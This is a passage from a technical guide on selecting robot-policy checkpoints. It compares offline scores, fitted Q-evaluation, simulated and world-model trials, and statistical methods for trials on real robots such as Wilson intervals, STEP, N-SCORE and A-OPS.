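|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with success | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best checkpoint ranked first | 44% | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Best checkpoint in top three | 75% | 59% | 54% | 25% |
| Best checkpoint in top five | 95% | 75% | 72% | 42% |

The 0.52 for validation loss hides large differences between tasks. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.97 on six tasks but negative on the other two. On a can-sorting task, the checkpoint chosen by validation loss fell short of the best one by 98% of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, compared with 4% for RACE. On a drawer task, validation loss did better, with a shortfall of 1% compared with 17% for RACE. RACE's main advantage was that it avoided very bad choices, which matters because an engineer wouldn't know in advance whether validation loss would work on their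 task.

The real-robot test used 1,800 rollouts on a Franka arm. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on three tasks and π0.5 on three others, then ran ten checkpoints per task 30 times each. For the diffusion policy, ranking checkpoints by validation loss tended to reverse their true order. The off-manifold norm correlated moderately with success, mostly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. RACE's ranking agreed with success on all three tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 on the one that put an apple in a bowl. The other scores did better for π0.5 than for the diffusion policy, but RACE still performed best.

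These are the best hardware results among the repairs, but each task used 50 demonstrations, 20 for training and 30 for validation. A team with that many might get a better policy by training on most of them, and the hardware tests don't show how well RACE works with fewer held-out recordings. Thirty rollouts also leave a standard error of about nine percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, so the true order of similar checkpoints is uncertain.

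Another difficulty is that the main results used values of k and the quantile tuned for each task. Averaged over the eight simulated tasks and three kinds of recording, RACE's correlation was 0.80 with tuned settings, 0.75 when only k varied by task, and 0.69 with the same settings throughout, which is still well above the off-manifold norm's 0.48. But a team can tune these settings only by measuring its checkpoints' success, which the score was supposed to avoid, so 0.69 is a more sensible expectation for a new task than 0.80.

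RACE also only ranks checkpoints, so the highest-scoring one could still fail most of the time if all the others are worse.

### When reinforcement learning finds another way

All of these scores are higher for actions similar to the recorded ones, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning can succeed in a way that no demonstrator tried. For example, the RoboCLIP policy that missed a cabinet's handle still opened the door by pushing near the hinge. A score based on demonstrations that use the handle would drop when the policy chose the other route.

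A policy that follows the demonstrated route can still score badly if it moves faster, as policies often learn to do. If it moves at 1.8 times the demonstrated speed, and the threshold is 20% of the recorded movement at each step, the deviation is 80% of the recorded movement, or four times the threshold. Each step then scores exp(−3), or 0.05, and after two steps the running product is below 0.003, even though the policy is better. Critical Interval MSE allows small shifts in timing, but probably not consistently faster movement.

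Scoring checkpoints against demonstrations could bias the choice towards early ones. Reinforcement learning often starts from an imitation policy and moves away from it, so the highest-scoring checkpoint may be the least trained. Moving away from the demonstrations can also be a sign of over-optimisation, so a low score could reflect either a clever shortcut or a policy that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

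None of these studies tests how well the scores rank checkpoints from a robot's own reinforcement-learning run. Kim and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Cowling scored only policies that learned by imitation. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained some policies by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings, but their detailed selection results are for an imitation policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can misjudge a policy that uses a valid approach missing from the demonstrations.

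One possible remedy is to add examples of the new approach to the recordings. RACE needs successful examples, but they don't have to come from people. In simulation, when the recordings were successful rollouts from a separately trained policy, RACE's correlation was 0.79, while validation loss's correlation fell to −0.10. On the real apple task, adding successful rollouts from the final checkpoint to the demonstrations raised RACE's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

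A team could do the same with successful rollouts from its reinforcement-learning run, once a person has confirmed that they succeeded. The rollouts should come from several stages of training, since recordings from the final checkpoint alone would favour policies that behave like that checkpoint. If some rollouts use the handle and others push near the hinge, the thresholds may become looser where the two approaches differ. But RACE compares each prediction with one recording at a time, so a policy that always pushes near the hinge could lose points on every recording that uses the handle.

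### Building the shortlist

These scores have the strongest support before reinforcement learning begins, when a team chooses which imitation checkpoint to start from. Even then, the team should use them to add candidates and should not discard a checkpoint because of its score alone. In the simulated RACE results, the top five of 12 checkpoints included the best one 95% of the time. At 50 rollouts each, testing five takes 250 rollouts, compared with 600 for all 12. Testing only the top three takes 150 but misses the best checkpoint in a quarter of runs.

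For a reinforcement-learning run, the team can check the score against results it already has. A six-hour run with a hands-off block of ten rollouts every 30 minutes gives 12 checkpoints with measured success rates. The team can score all 12 and calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the success rates. A useless score would reach about 0.5 or more by chance one time in twenty, so a correlation of 0.2 is no reason to trust the score. A low correlation doesn't prove that the score is useless either, because success rates from only ten rollouts are noisy, which lowers the correlation even for a good score. A strongly negative correlation is a clear warning that the score may be penalising what the policy has learned.

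If the check is encouraging, the shortlist could contain the two or three highest-scoring checkpoints, the last checkpoint, and the best one from the hands-off blocks. If it isn't, the team should ignore the score and shortlist only the other candidates.

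## Shortlisting by estimated value and by simulated trials

A team can also rank checkpoints by how often they are expected to succeed, rather than by comparing them with a demonstrator. It can estimate this from recorded rollouts, or run every checkpoint in a simulated copy of the task. Neither method moves the real robot or penalises a policy just for opening a door differently from the demonstrator. But in place of the missing true reward, the estimates rely on success labels for the recordings, and the simulated trials rely on the simulation behaving like the real task.

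### Fitted Q-evaluation

A *Q-value* is the total reward expected if a policy takes a particular action now and then acts as usual until the rollout ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is slightly below 1. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the Q-value is the chance of success, reduced slightly for each step needed to succeed.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) estimates Q-values for a checkpoint from rollouts of other policies:

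1. Collect recorded rollouts, including failures. For each time step, the log must contain what the robot sensed, what it did, the reward, and what it sensed next.
2. Freeze the checkpoint and create a new network, Q, which takes a sensor reading and an action and outputs a value.
3. For each logged step, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). Here r is the logged reward, s′ is the next sensor reading, and π(s′) is the action the checkpoint would take there. On the last step, the target is just r.
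4. Train Q to match the targets, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the improved network.
5. Average Q over the starting situations in the log, using the checkpoint's own first action. This is the checkpoint's score.

Because π(s′) comes from the checkpoint, not the log, the same recordings give different scores to different checkpoints. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, uses these scores to choose which checkpoint to deploy.

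Suppose a log contains 20 attempts to open a drawer, each with two steps. The robot gripped the handle in 16 attempts and slipped off in the other four, which ended there. It then pulled straight in eight attempts, opening the drawer six times, and pulled at an angle in the other eight, opening it twice. Two checkpoints grip the handle in the same way, but one always pulls straight and the other always pulls at an angle. With γ = 0.9 and Q starting at zero, FQE needs two passes:

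| Checkpoint | First pass: value of the pull | Second pass: value of the grip |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls straight | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.9 × 16/20 × 0.75 = 0.54 |
| Pulls at an angle | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 16/20 × 0.25 = 0.18 |

Gripping earns no reward by itself, so its value stays at zero in the first pass. In the second pass, its target is 0.9 times the value of the pull when the grip held, and zero when it slipped. Each pass carries the reward back by one step, so a real task with hundreds of steps needs many passes.

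### Who labels the log

The six and two successes in this example came from someone who decided which attempts had opened the drawer. Suppose an automatic judge had labelled the log instead, and five of the six failed angled pulls had opened the drawer above the correct one. If the judge counted those five as successes, the value of the angled pull would rise to 7/8 and the checkpoint's score to 0.63. The worse checkpoint would then rank first, even though the FQE calculation was correct.

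With FQE, the team therefore has to judge success in the logged recordings instead of in new rollouts of each checkpoint. This saves work because each recording needs only one label, however many checkpoints the team compares. *RoboFQE* (2026), which applies FQE to policies that use cameras, labels each recording once and reuses that label for every checkpoint. A success detector provides the labels when the true outcome is unavailable. Running 100 checkpoints 50 times each would produce 5,000 new rollouts to label, whereas a log of 500 recordings needs a tenth as many labels and no extra robot time.

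A reinforcement-learning run already produces a suitable log for FQE, since the robot records its failures as well as its successes. Demonstrations alone are a poor log because they contain no failures. But in a system such as HIL-SERL, most of the rewards in the run's log come from the classifier that was used to train the policy. If the policy has learned to fool that classifier, FQE will assign a high value to the same behavior. People should therefore relabel at least the recordings the team uses for selection.

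According to *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), a rollout that hits its time limit looks the same in the data as one that failed, so the value estimates come out too low. The person labelling the log should therefore mark cut-off attempts separately from failures. Robots also retry after mistakes, so progress rises and falls within a rollout and is harder to estimate.

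### How well the estimates rank policies

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested FQE in simulation. They trained 256 policies for each task, varying the algorithm, network size, training length and other settings, and ran each policy 100 times to measure its actual value.

The results depended on how far a policy had moved from the recorded behaviour. Two of the three algorithms encourage the policy to stay close to that behaviour, and for their policies FQE had a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks. The third, D4PG, lets the policy choose whatever actions have the highest Q-values. For D4PG policies on tasks with a simulated humanoid, the rank correlation was quite low and the estimates were much too high. The log probably contains few examples of what such a policy does, so the network has to extrapolate.

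Many algorithms train a Q-network alongside the policy, but its values are unreliable for choosing checkpoints. Paine and colleagues found that these values overestimated nearly every policy. In extreme cases, they made D4PG's policy look like the best when it was the worst. The policy was trained to maximise these values, so using them for selection breaks the rule against certifying a policy with the same signal that trained it. FQE, which trains a new Q-network for each checkpoint, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it.

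For the two cautious algorithms, the best of the five policies with the highest FQE scores was often almost as good as the best policy in the whole set. This is encouraging for shortlisting, but the experiments included no real robots, and choosing FQE's own settings remains an open problem.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports an older study of robotic grasping on hardware that used SoftOPC. This measure subtracts the average Q-value of all recorded actions from the average Q-value of actions in successful recordings. Across 15 models, SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. The average mismatch between Q-values and their targets, which needs no separate success labels, had a correlation of only 0.48. However, the models' real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and neighbouring checkpoints from one run would usually be much harder to rank.

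According to the same survey, estimates improve when the policies that produced the log resemble the ones under evaluation, which is a reason to use recent rollouts from the same training run. Even then, the scores are better for shortlisting than for a final choice. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered such estimates too imprecise for choosing which policy to deploy, and combined them with a limited number of trials.

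### Reading Q-values during training

Two earlier methods select a checkpoint using the Q-values that training already produces. Both use conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed log. CQL lowers the Q-values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises those of the recorded actions, so that the policy is less likely to choose actions whose values are mostly guesses.

In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) plot the average Q-value of the recorded actions during training. If it rises and then falls, they treat the run as overfitting and select the checkpoint at the peak, or in some cases the next one. Late in such a run, conservative Q-learning (CQL) has lowered the values of other actions so much that the recorded actions appear best. The policy then moves back towards imitating the recorded data, including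 its failures.

They tested this on a WidowX arm that had to pick up and place an object. The log held 200 rollouts from a script that succeeded 35% of the time. The curve suggested using the checkpoint from epoch 50. They then added a regulariser that limits how much detail the Q-network can use, and retrained.

| Checkpoint | Successes in nine trials, plain CQL | Successes in nine trials, with the regulariser |
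|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 7 | 3 |
| Epoch 75 | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch 100 | 4 | 7 |
| Epoch 200 | 2 | 7 |

Nine trials per checkpoint give only weak evidence that epoch 50 is better than epoch 75. If the two were equally good, chance would split their 11 successes at least this strongly in favour of epoch 50 about one time in six. The last column may be more useful. With the regulariser added to training, the Q-values rose and levelled off, and every checkpoint from epoch 75 onwards worked well, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

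A year later, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2022) used a different rule in *Pre-Training for Robots*. Their system, PTR, trains a policy on a large collection of robot recordings, then adapts it to a new task with 10 to 15 demonstrations. They plotted the Q-values along held-out demonstrations and picked, by eye, the checkpoints where the values came closest to rising steadily. This usually left one or two candidates.

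The rule follows from the definition of a Q-value. If a demonstration ends with a single reward of 1, the Q-value k steps before the end should be about γ^k. With γ = 0.96, that is 0.29 at 30 steps before the end, 0.66 at ten steps, and 1 at the end. Early in training, the values fluctuated. Later they rose along the demonstration, but with too much training they became almost flat, with nearly the same value at the start of the task as at the end. On a door-opening task, a checkpoint with rising values opened the door, while an over-trained one with flat values failed.

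This rule also depends on labels. The recordings had no rewards, so Kumar and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the last three steps of each one, because people often stopped recording up to a second after finishing. That is reasonable for successful demonstrations, but if a log included failures, someone would have to find them first. As with progress models, a useless network can satisfy the rule by tracking elapsed time. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, its Q-values should fall partway through.

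Each paper's hardware comparison of selected and rejected checkpoints covered only one task. The rules are useful for spotting overtraining with CQL, but there is little reason to expect other algorithms to produce the same curves.

### Trials in a simulated copy

A simulator provides a true reward, but only for the simulated copy of the task. Someone also has to code the success check, and the built-in checks of one simulated kitchen matched human judgments on only 69% of rollouts. Simulated trials take few enough resources to allow very thorough tests, such as the 900 rollouts per checkpoint in the humanoid balance study.

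Simulated trials are useful for shortlisting if the checkpoints that do best in simulation also do best on the robot. *Physical AI* reports on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot setups. For six checkpoints of policies for a Google robot, simulated and real success had an average correlation of 0.924 across three types of task when the simulator's images matched the real camera view. The squared error on recorded actions, with its sign reversed so that higher meant better, had a correlation of only 0.308 with real success.

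Six checkpoints are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely. For a single task type, a measured correlation of 0.924 would be compatible with true values from about 0.45 to 0.99.

The correlation would also be lower among checkpoints with similar real success rates. If simulated success equals real success plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.924 implies that the error's standard deviation is 41% of that of real success. If real success had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the error's would be about 10 points. Among late checkpoints whose real success has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same error would reduce the correlation to about 0.4. A simulator that reliably separates good policies from bad ones may therefore be unreliable for picking the best of ten good checkpoints.

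A constant error would shift every checkpoint equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The drawer results from *CriticHack* show how the error can vary. The simulated figures below are the starting policy's rate plus the average change during training.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Success, real | Wrong-object failures, simulated | Wrong-object failures, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
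| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 31.1% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

The three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot, on both measures. The real success rates of 17.5% and 20.0% differ by only three successes in 120 trials, so the agreement on the order of those two could be luck. For every policy, the real success rate was about 64% of the simulated rate. But for wrong-object failures, the gap between simulated and real rates nearly vanished after Robometer training. These failures became 1.8 times as common in simulation and 2.9 times as common on the robot, so an engineer relying on the simulator would have underestimated the increase. The 2.9 figure is rough because the starting policy had only ten such failures on the robot.

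Simulated and real rankings are likely to disagree when checkpoints differ in something the simulator copies badly. If one checkpoint relies on the cabinet's colour and another on its shape, unrealistic lighting will hurt the first more. If one pushes a peg hard against its hole and another wiggles it in, the ranking will depend on the simulated friction. Simulated trials that always start with the cup within easy reach also can't test which checkpoint handles awkward positions.

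Training and testing in the same simulator adds another problem, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics, which would also inflate its test scores. The humanoid study reduced this risk by selecting checkpoints in a different simulator from the one used for training.

### World models as simulators

Building a simulator by hand takes time, so some researchers train one on recordings. The resulting network, called a *world model*, predicts what the robot will sense after each action, and often the reward. A program can use these predictions to test a policy or plan actions. But training a world model also produces many checkpoints, and someone has to decide which to trust.

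*Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) studied this choice in LunarLander, a small simulated game in which a spacecraft fires one of three engines, or none, to land between two flags. Smolyanskiy trained world models on flights by human pilots, saved 100 checkpoints per run, and tested each checkpoint by having a planner use it to fly 20 episodes. At each step, the planner used the checkpoint to predict the results of many 25-action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one, and then planned again.

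In many runs, the planner's results improved and then collapsed. Validation loss kept improving throughout, so it could not be used to detect the collapse. The first version of the paper reported another measure that seemed to work: the share of the model's reward prediction that depends on parts of its internal state that observations can reveal. In one training run, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the planner's results.

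Smolyanskiy then repeated the test on more runs and withdrew the claim. The correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, so a rule that picked good checkpoints in one run would have picked bad ones in another. Smolyanskiy also searched for a replacement, summarising 27 measures in four ways each and checking whether any of the 108 summaries predicted how badly a run would collapse. None predicted it better than the best of 108 unrelated measures could by chance. The most promising had a correlation of 0.82 in the original 17 runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 in two tests on 12 new runs.

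Only the flight results ranked the checkpoints, and even those needed smoothing. Early in one run, a checkpoint averaged 173.5 over its 20 episodes, but its neighbours did so much worse that the smoothed average stayed below 100. A run also collapsed on one graphics card but not on another, despite the same settings and random seed. A selection rule's success in one run is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the next.

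In Smolyanskiy's LunarLander experiments, where the penalty for a crash is 100 points, the world model predicted a reward of about −80 when given the observations from a recorded crash. When it had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted between −7 and −10 in every run. A reckless policy would probably look much better in such a model than it is. Before using a world model to evaluate policies, a team should replay the actions from known failures and check that the model predicts them. LunarLander's observations are just eight numbers, and results may differ for a robot with cameras, though there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to be easier there.

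*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower test, which checks whether a world model is sensitive to irrelevant visual changes. The model receives the same recording twice, once with its images altered, for example by blurring. It predicts forward from each version using the same actions, and the test measures how far the two predictions diverge. The test also checks that the model still separates different situations, because a model that always predicted the same thing would show no divergence. The test can reject a fragile checkpoint, but passing it does not prove the checkpoint is robust, since both predictions could agree and be wrong.

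### The best average and the best worst case

Someone has to rank the candidates from the trial results, whether the simulator is hand-built or learned. Smolyanskiy also trained landing policies inside nine of the world-model checkpoints from one run, saved 20 versions of each policy, and flew every version 100 times in the actual game. A return above 200 counts as a perfect landing and one below −100 as a catastrophe. The table compares two ways of choosing among the 20 versions.

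| World model from epoch | Chosen by mean: mean return | Worst return | Catastrophes | Chosen by worst case: mean return | Worst return | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 206 | −157 | 5 | 182 | −155 | 8 |
| 100 | 223 | −108 | 1 | 65 | −80 | 0 |
| 280 | 217 | −179 | 2 | 191 | −40 | 0 |

Choosing by worst case with the world model from epoch 280 lowers average return by 26 points and avoids both catastrophes. With the world model from epoch 100, it lowers average return by 158 points. The epoch 100 model also produced the highest average in the study, so someone who looked only at averages would have chosen it and had no good alternative if catastrophes mattered.

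The worst case is also an unreliable statistic because it depends on a single episode. In the first row, choosing by worst case improves the worst return by less than three points but raises the number of catastrophes from five to eight. A count of serious failures is more informative, though zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Results also get worse on new trials. When Smolyanskiy flew the policy with the mean of 217 for another 100 episodes, its mean fell to 190 and its catastrophes rose from two to five. For a robot, the team could set a limit on each kind of serious failure in advance and choose the checkpoint with the highest success rate that stays within the limits. They could then confirm its success and failure rates with new trials.

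### Comparing the methods

As with the demonstration scores, a team can check any of these methods against its hands-off blocks. It should also use them only to add candidates to the shortlist, not to remove any. The team needs to check a simulator separately for each listed failure.

| Method | Substitute for the true reward | Data needed | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Success labels on the log | Recorded successes and failures | Labelling the log, and training one network per checkpoint | Overestimates policies that act unlike the log |
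| Peak in average Q-value | Rewards in the training log | The log used for training | Almost none | Depends on the training algorithm, with little hardware evidence |
| Q-values that rise along a demonstration | The assumption that each demonstration ends in success | A few held-out demonstrations | A person inspecting plots | Values that only track time also rise, and retries break the pattern |
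| Trials in a hand-built simulator | A coded success check in a copy of the task | Measurements and images of the real scene | Building and checking the copy | Errors that affect some checkpoints more than others |
| Trials in a learned world model | Predicted rewards or outcomes | Many recordings, including failures | Training the model and choosing its checkpoint | Can make rare disasters look mild, even with low validation loss |

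## Testing the shortlist on the robot

Offline scores and simulated trials can help a team shortlist checkpoints, but they can't show how often a checkpoint will work. Even Kim and colleagues say that a checkpoint chosen by RACE still needs testing in deployment. The team therefore makes the final comparison on the robot, usually with fewer trials than it would like.

### A plan for the trials

Conditions in a lab can change without anyone noticing. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data on real robots, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in 0 of 8 from identical start positions. If nothing relevant had changed, all 13 successes would fall in the first 20 of the 28 trials by chance only about once in 500 times. A team that tested one checkpoint before such a change and another after it would wrongly conclude that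 the second checkpoint was worse.

The following plan protects against this and against bias in the person scoring:

1. **Write the rule first.** It states the number of trials, the success criterion, the limit on each serious failure, and what happens if two checkpoints tie.
2. **Fix the start positions.** The team lists perhaps ten arrangements of the objects, including awkward ones, and uses the same list for every checkpoint. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest laying a saved image over the live camera view, so that the operator can put each object back in the same place.
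3. **Interleave the checkpoints.** The robot runs every checkpoint once from one start position, in random order, then moves to another position. Daylight, hot motors and a worn gripper then affect all checkpoints about equally.
4. **Hide the identities.** In *Mulligan*, the researchers keep the list of which policy ran in each trial sealed until the session is over, then sort the outcomes by policy.
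5. **Record one outcome per trial.** It is a success, an ordinary failure or a named serious failure. If a person has to stop the robot for safety, the trial counts as a serious failure.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the same people run all the trials, and that none of them recorded the demonstrations. Someone who has spent weeks steering the robot knows how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

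Nobody should help the robot during these trials, as in the hands-off blocks. *Mulligan* keeps such trials separate from sessions in which operators correct the policy, because operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible. Some of the rollouts they interrupt would have succeeded anyway, so counting every intervention as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is.

Using the same start positions also allows a paired comparison. Suppose two checkpoints each run once from the same 30 positions. Both succeed from 18 and both fail from 5. The first alone succeeds from 6, and the second alone from 1. Their success rates are 80% and 63%, but their outcomes differ at only seven positions. If the checkpoints were equally good, seven such differences would split at least as unevenly as six to one, in either direction, about one time in eight.

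### What 30 trials can tell apart

A success rate from a few dozen trials is only a rough estimate. The *95% Wilson interval* shows how rough. It contains every true success rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of trials. The square root is the standard error that the trials would have if p were the true rate.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
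|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |

A checkpoint that succeeds in 21 of 30 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 83%. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

Comparing two checkpoints is harder still, because both results are uncertain. A team needs about 40 trials of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 70% and 80%, it needs about 290 trials of each, or nearly ten hours of robot time in total at a minute per trial.

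Choosing a checkpoint doesn't require that much proof, though. If two checkpoints differ by three percentage points, picking the wrong one loses three points, so the team can take the one that did better. It needs strong evidence when a mistake would be serious, for example when the new checkpoint would replace one that already works well.

The interval describes one saved checkpoint, not the method that trained it. A second training run with the same settings could produce a policy whose performance falls outside the interval. That matters to a researcher comparing training methods, but not to an engineer who will load this particular checkpoint.

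### The lucky checkpoint

Keeping the highest scorer overstates its success rate, and the effect is large when trials are few. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets ten trials. One checkpoint has a 97.2% chance of scoring nine or less. The chance that all ten do so is 0.972^10, or about 75%, so a quarter of the time at least one of them scores a perfect ten. The same calculation for each possible score gives:

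| Score of the best-looking checkpoint | Probability |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 or lower | 20% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 25% |

On average, the best-looking checkpoint scores 9.0 out of 10, about 20 percentage points above its true success rate. A Wilson interval doesn't correct for this, because the formula assumes that the checkpoint was chosen before its results were seen. For ten successes in ten trials, the interval runs from 72% to 100%, which excludes the true rate of 70%.

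More trials reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 50 trials each, the highest score among these ten checkpoints would still average about 80%. The effect is weaker when the checkpoints differ in quality, because the one that scores highest is then more likely to be better than the rest.

The team should therefore report only the results of new trials of the winning checkpoint. If it succeeded in 9 out of 10 trials during selection and 35 out of 50 afterwards, the team should report 70%. Pooling the two sets would give 73%, which is still inflated by the luck that helped the checkpoint get selected.

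After a disappointing second result, a team might retest the runner-up and keep whichever checkpoint has the higher new score. This would be another selection based on scores, so the winner would need a new set of trials.

### Stopping once the evidence is enough

Running a fixed 50 trials per checkpoint wastes time if one checkpoint is obviously worse after 15. But a team can't just run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first positive result, because each test is another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced tests, each at a nominal error rate of 5%, a team comparing two equally good policies would wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time. Adding 20 trials because the first 50 were inconclusive also raises the false-positive rate, for the same reason.

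*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets the team check the results after every pair of trials. The team chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials. Before testing starts, a program calculates which combinations of successes would end the comparison at each check. It spreads the permitted error evenly, so with a 5% error rate and a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each pair of trials can add up to 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false result. Within that limit, the program makes the stopping conditions as easy to meet as possible.

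One of their hardware tests compared two checkpoints from a single training run for a two-armed robot that folds a towel. The earlier checkpoint, from step 10,000, succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and the later one, from step 80,000, in 92%. Applied to the recorded results in order, STEP reached a decision after 19 trials of each checkpoint, which would have saved 62 of the 100 trials. Setting the maximum at 500 trials per checkpoint instead of 50 delayed the decision by only four trials, to trial 23.

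Policies on a shortlist will rarely differ this much. When Snyder and colleagues compared two open vision-language-action models at putting a carrot on a plate, the models succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, and none of the sequential tests reached a decision. A team with this result hasn't shown either policy to be better, and can choose on other grounds, such as speed or the type of failure.

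A success label also throws information away, since a robot that drops the cup just above the shelf gets the same zero as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, that checkpoint B is better than checkpoint A. X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials

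new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores, between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much one pair of trials counts, and the program can adjust it using earlier trials only. For a 5% error rate, the test stops when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, each pair of trials multiplies X by 1.5 if only B wins, halves it if only A wins, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. Eight wins in a row for B would take X past 20. If B is no better than A, X behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, and the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20, however often the team checks the results.

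Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to recorded trials from the large-behaviour-model study. The table gives the total number of trials across five tasks. Where a test reached no decision on a task, the total includes every trial planned for that task.

| | Fixed plan | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

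Partial credit saved a lot of trials, but it measures average progress rather than how often a policy finishes the task. Suppose one checkpoint always completes the first five of six steps but never the last, while another completes all six half the time and three the rest of the time. The first has the higher average progress, 0.83 against 0.75, but it never succeeds. In the hardware results, partial credit separated the policies on two tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, where 50 trials of each policy had not separated their success rates. The team should still choose by success rate if the checkpoint will run without further training, and use partial credit to drop weak candidates early or to choose a checkpoint to train further.

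Comparing several checkpoints requires a stricter threshold. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, and a simple correction divides the 5% error rate among them. Each pair then has to reach X = 200 instead of 20. In the example above, that takes 14 straight wins instead of 8.

Both tests also assume that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution of starting conditions. If the start positions run from easy to hard, a test that stops after 19 trials has compared the checkpoints mostly on easy positions, so the order should be random. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the difference between policies, because a lucky streak makes the test more likely to stop. Here too, the winner's success rate should be estimated from fresh trials.

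### Using earlier estimates to choose the next trial

STEP and N-SCORE ignore everything the team knew about the checkpoints before the first trial. Active Offline Policy Selection (A-OPS), the method of Konyushkova and colleagues, starts from that knowledge and uses it to decide which policy the robot should try next:

1. Fitted Q-evaluation gives every candidate a starting estimate from recorded rollouts.
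2. A program shows all the candidates the same recorded situations and measures the average distance d between the actions of each pair. The method assumes that policies with similar actions perform similarly, and sets the correlation between their true values to exp(−d/l), where l is a constant fitted to the data.
3. A *Gaussian process*, which treats all the unknown values as one joint normal distribution, combines the estimates with the results so far. It gives each policy a predicted value m and a variance v.
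4. The robot runs the policy with the highest m + √(βv). The constant β controls how strongly the method favours policies it is unsure about.
5. The program updates every prediction and repeats the last two steps until the trials run out. The team then takes the policy with the highest m.

Suppose the method predicts a 60% success rate for each of three checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The robot runs the first checkpoint ten times and succeeds eight times. The method gives roughly equal weight to the prediction and the ten trials, so the first checkpoint's predicted rate rises by about 10 points, to 70%. The second checkpoint acts similarly to the first, with a correlation of 0.61, so its predicted rate rises by 6 points without any trials. The third acts differently, with a correlation of 0.14, so its predicted rate rises by only 1 point.

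The method can therefore handle many candidates if they are similar. In simulated robot-arm tasks, its results hardly changed when the number of candidates rose from 25 to 200, while the usual approach of testing all policies equally did much worse.

Konyushkova and colleagues also tested A-OPS on a real robot arm that stacks objects of various shapes. They had 36 trained policies and selected among 20 at a time. The offline estimates alone ranked these policies very well, but after fewer than 200 evaluations A-OPS chose better ones on average. The results varied a lot between repetitions.

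In a summary for DeepMind, Konyushkova and colleagues report that finding a nearly optimal policy among the 20 took as long as evaluating two policies in the usual way. This tenfold saving is relative to the usual way, which they describe as thousands of interactions with the robot per policy. Each evaluation in the experiment also consisted of five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects, so 200 evaluations would be 1,000 attempts. A team that planned to give each candidate 30 trials should expect a much smaller saving.

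Their other hardware experiment is closer to choosing a checkpoint. They took 69 checkpoints from the training of the best policy, predicted the value of each from the full results for the 36 policies, and ran the five most promising on the robot. All five did better than the checkpoint then in use, by 1.55% to 4.95%. The best came from step 983,000, only 20,000 steps before the one in use.

These percentages refer to discounted return, not success rate. The robot earned a reward for every step in which the objects were stacked, so a policy could score higher by stacking faster. The results table has no error margins, and if all six checkpoints were equally good, the incumbent would still come last one time in six. The experiment shows that the method can find promising checkpoints without running all 69, but it is weak evidence that the new ones were better than the incumbent.

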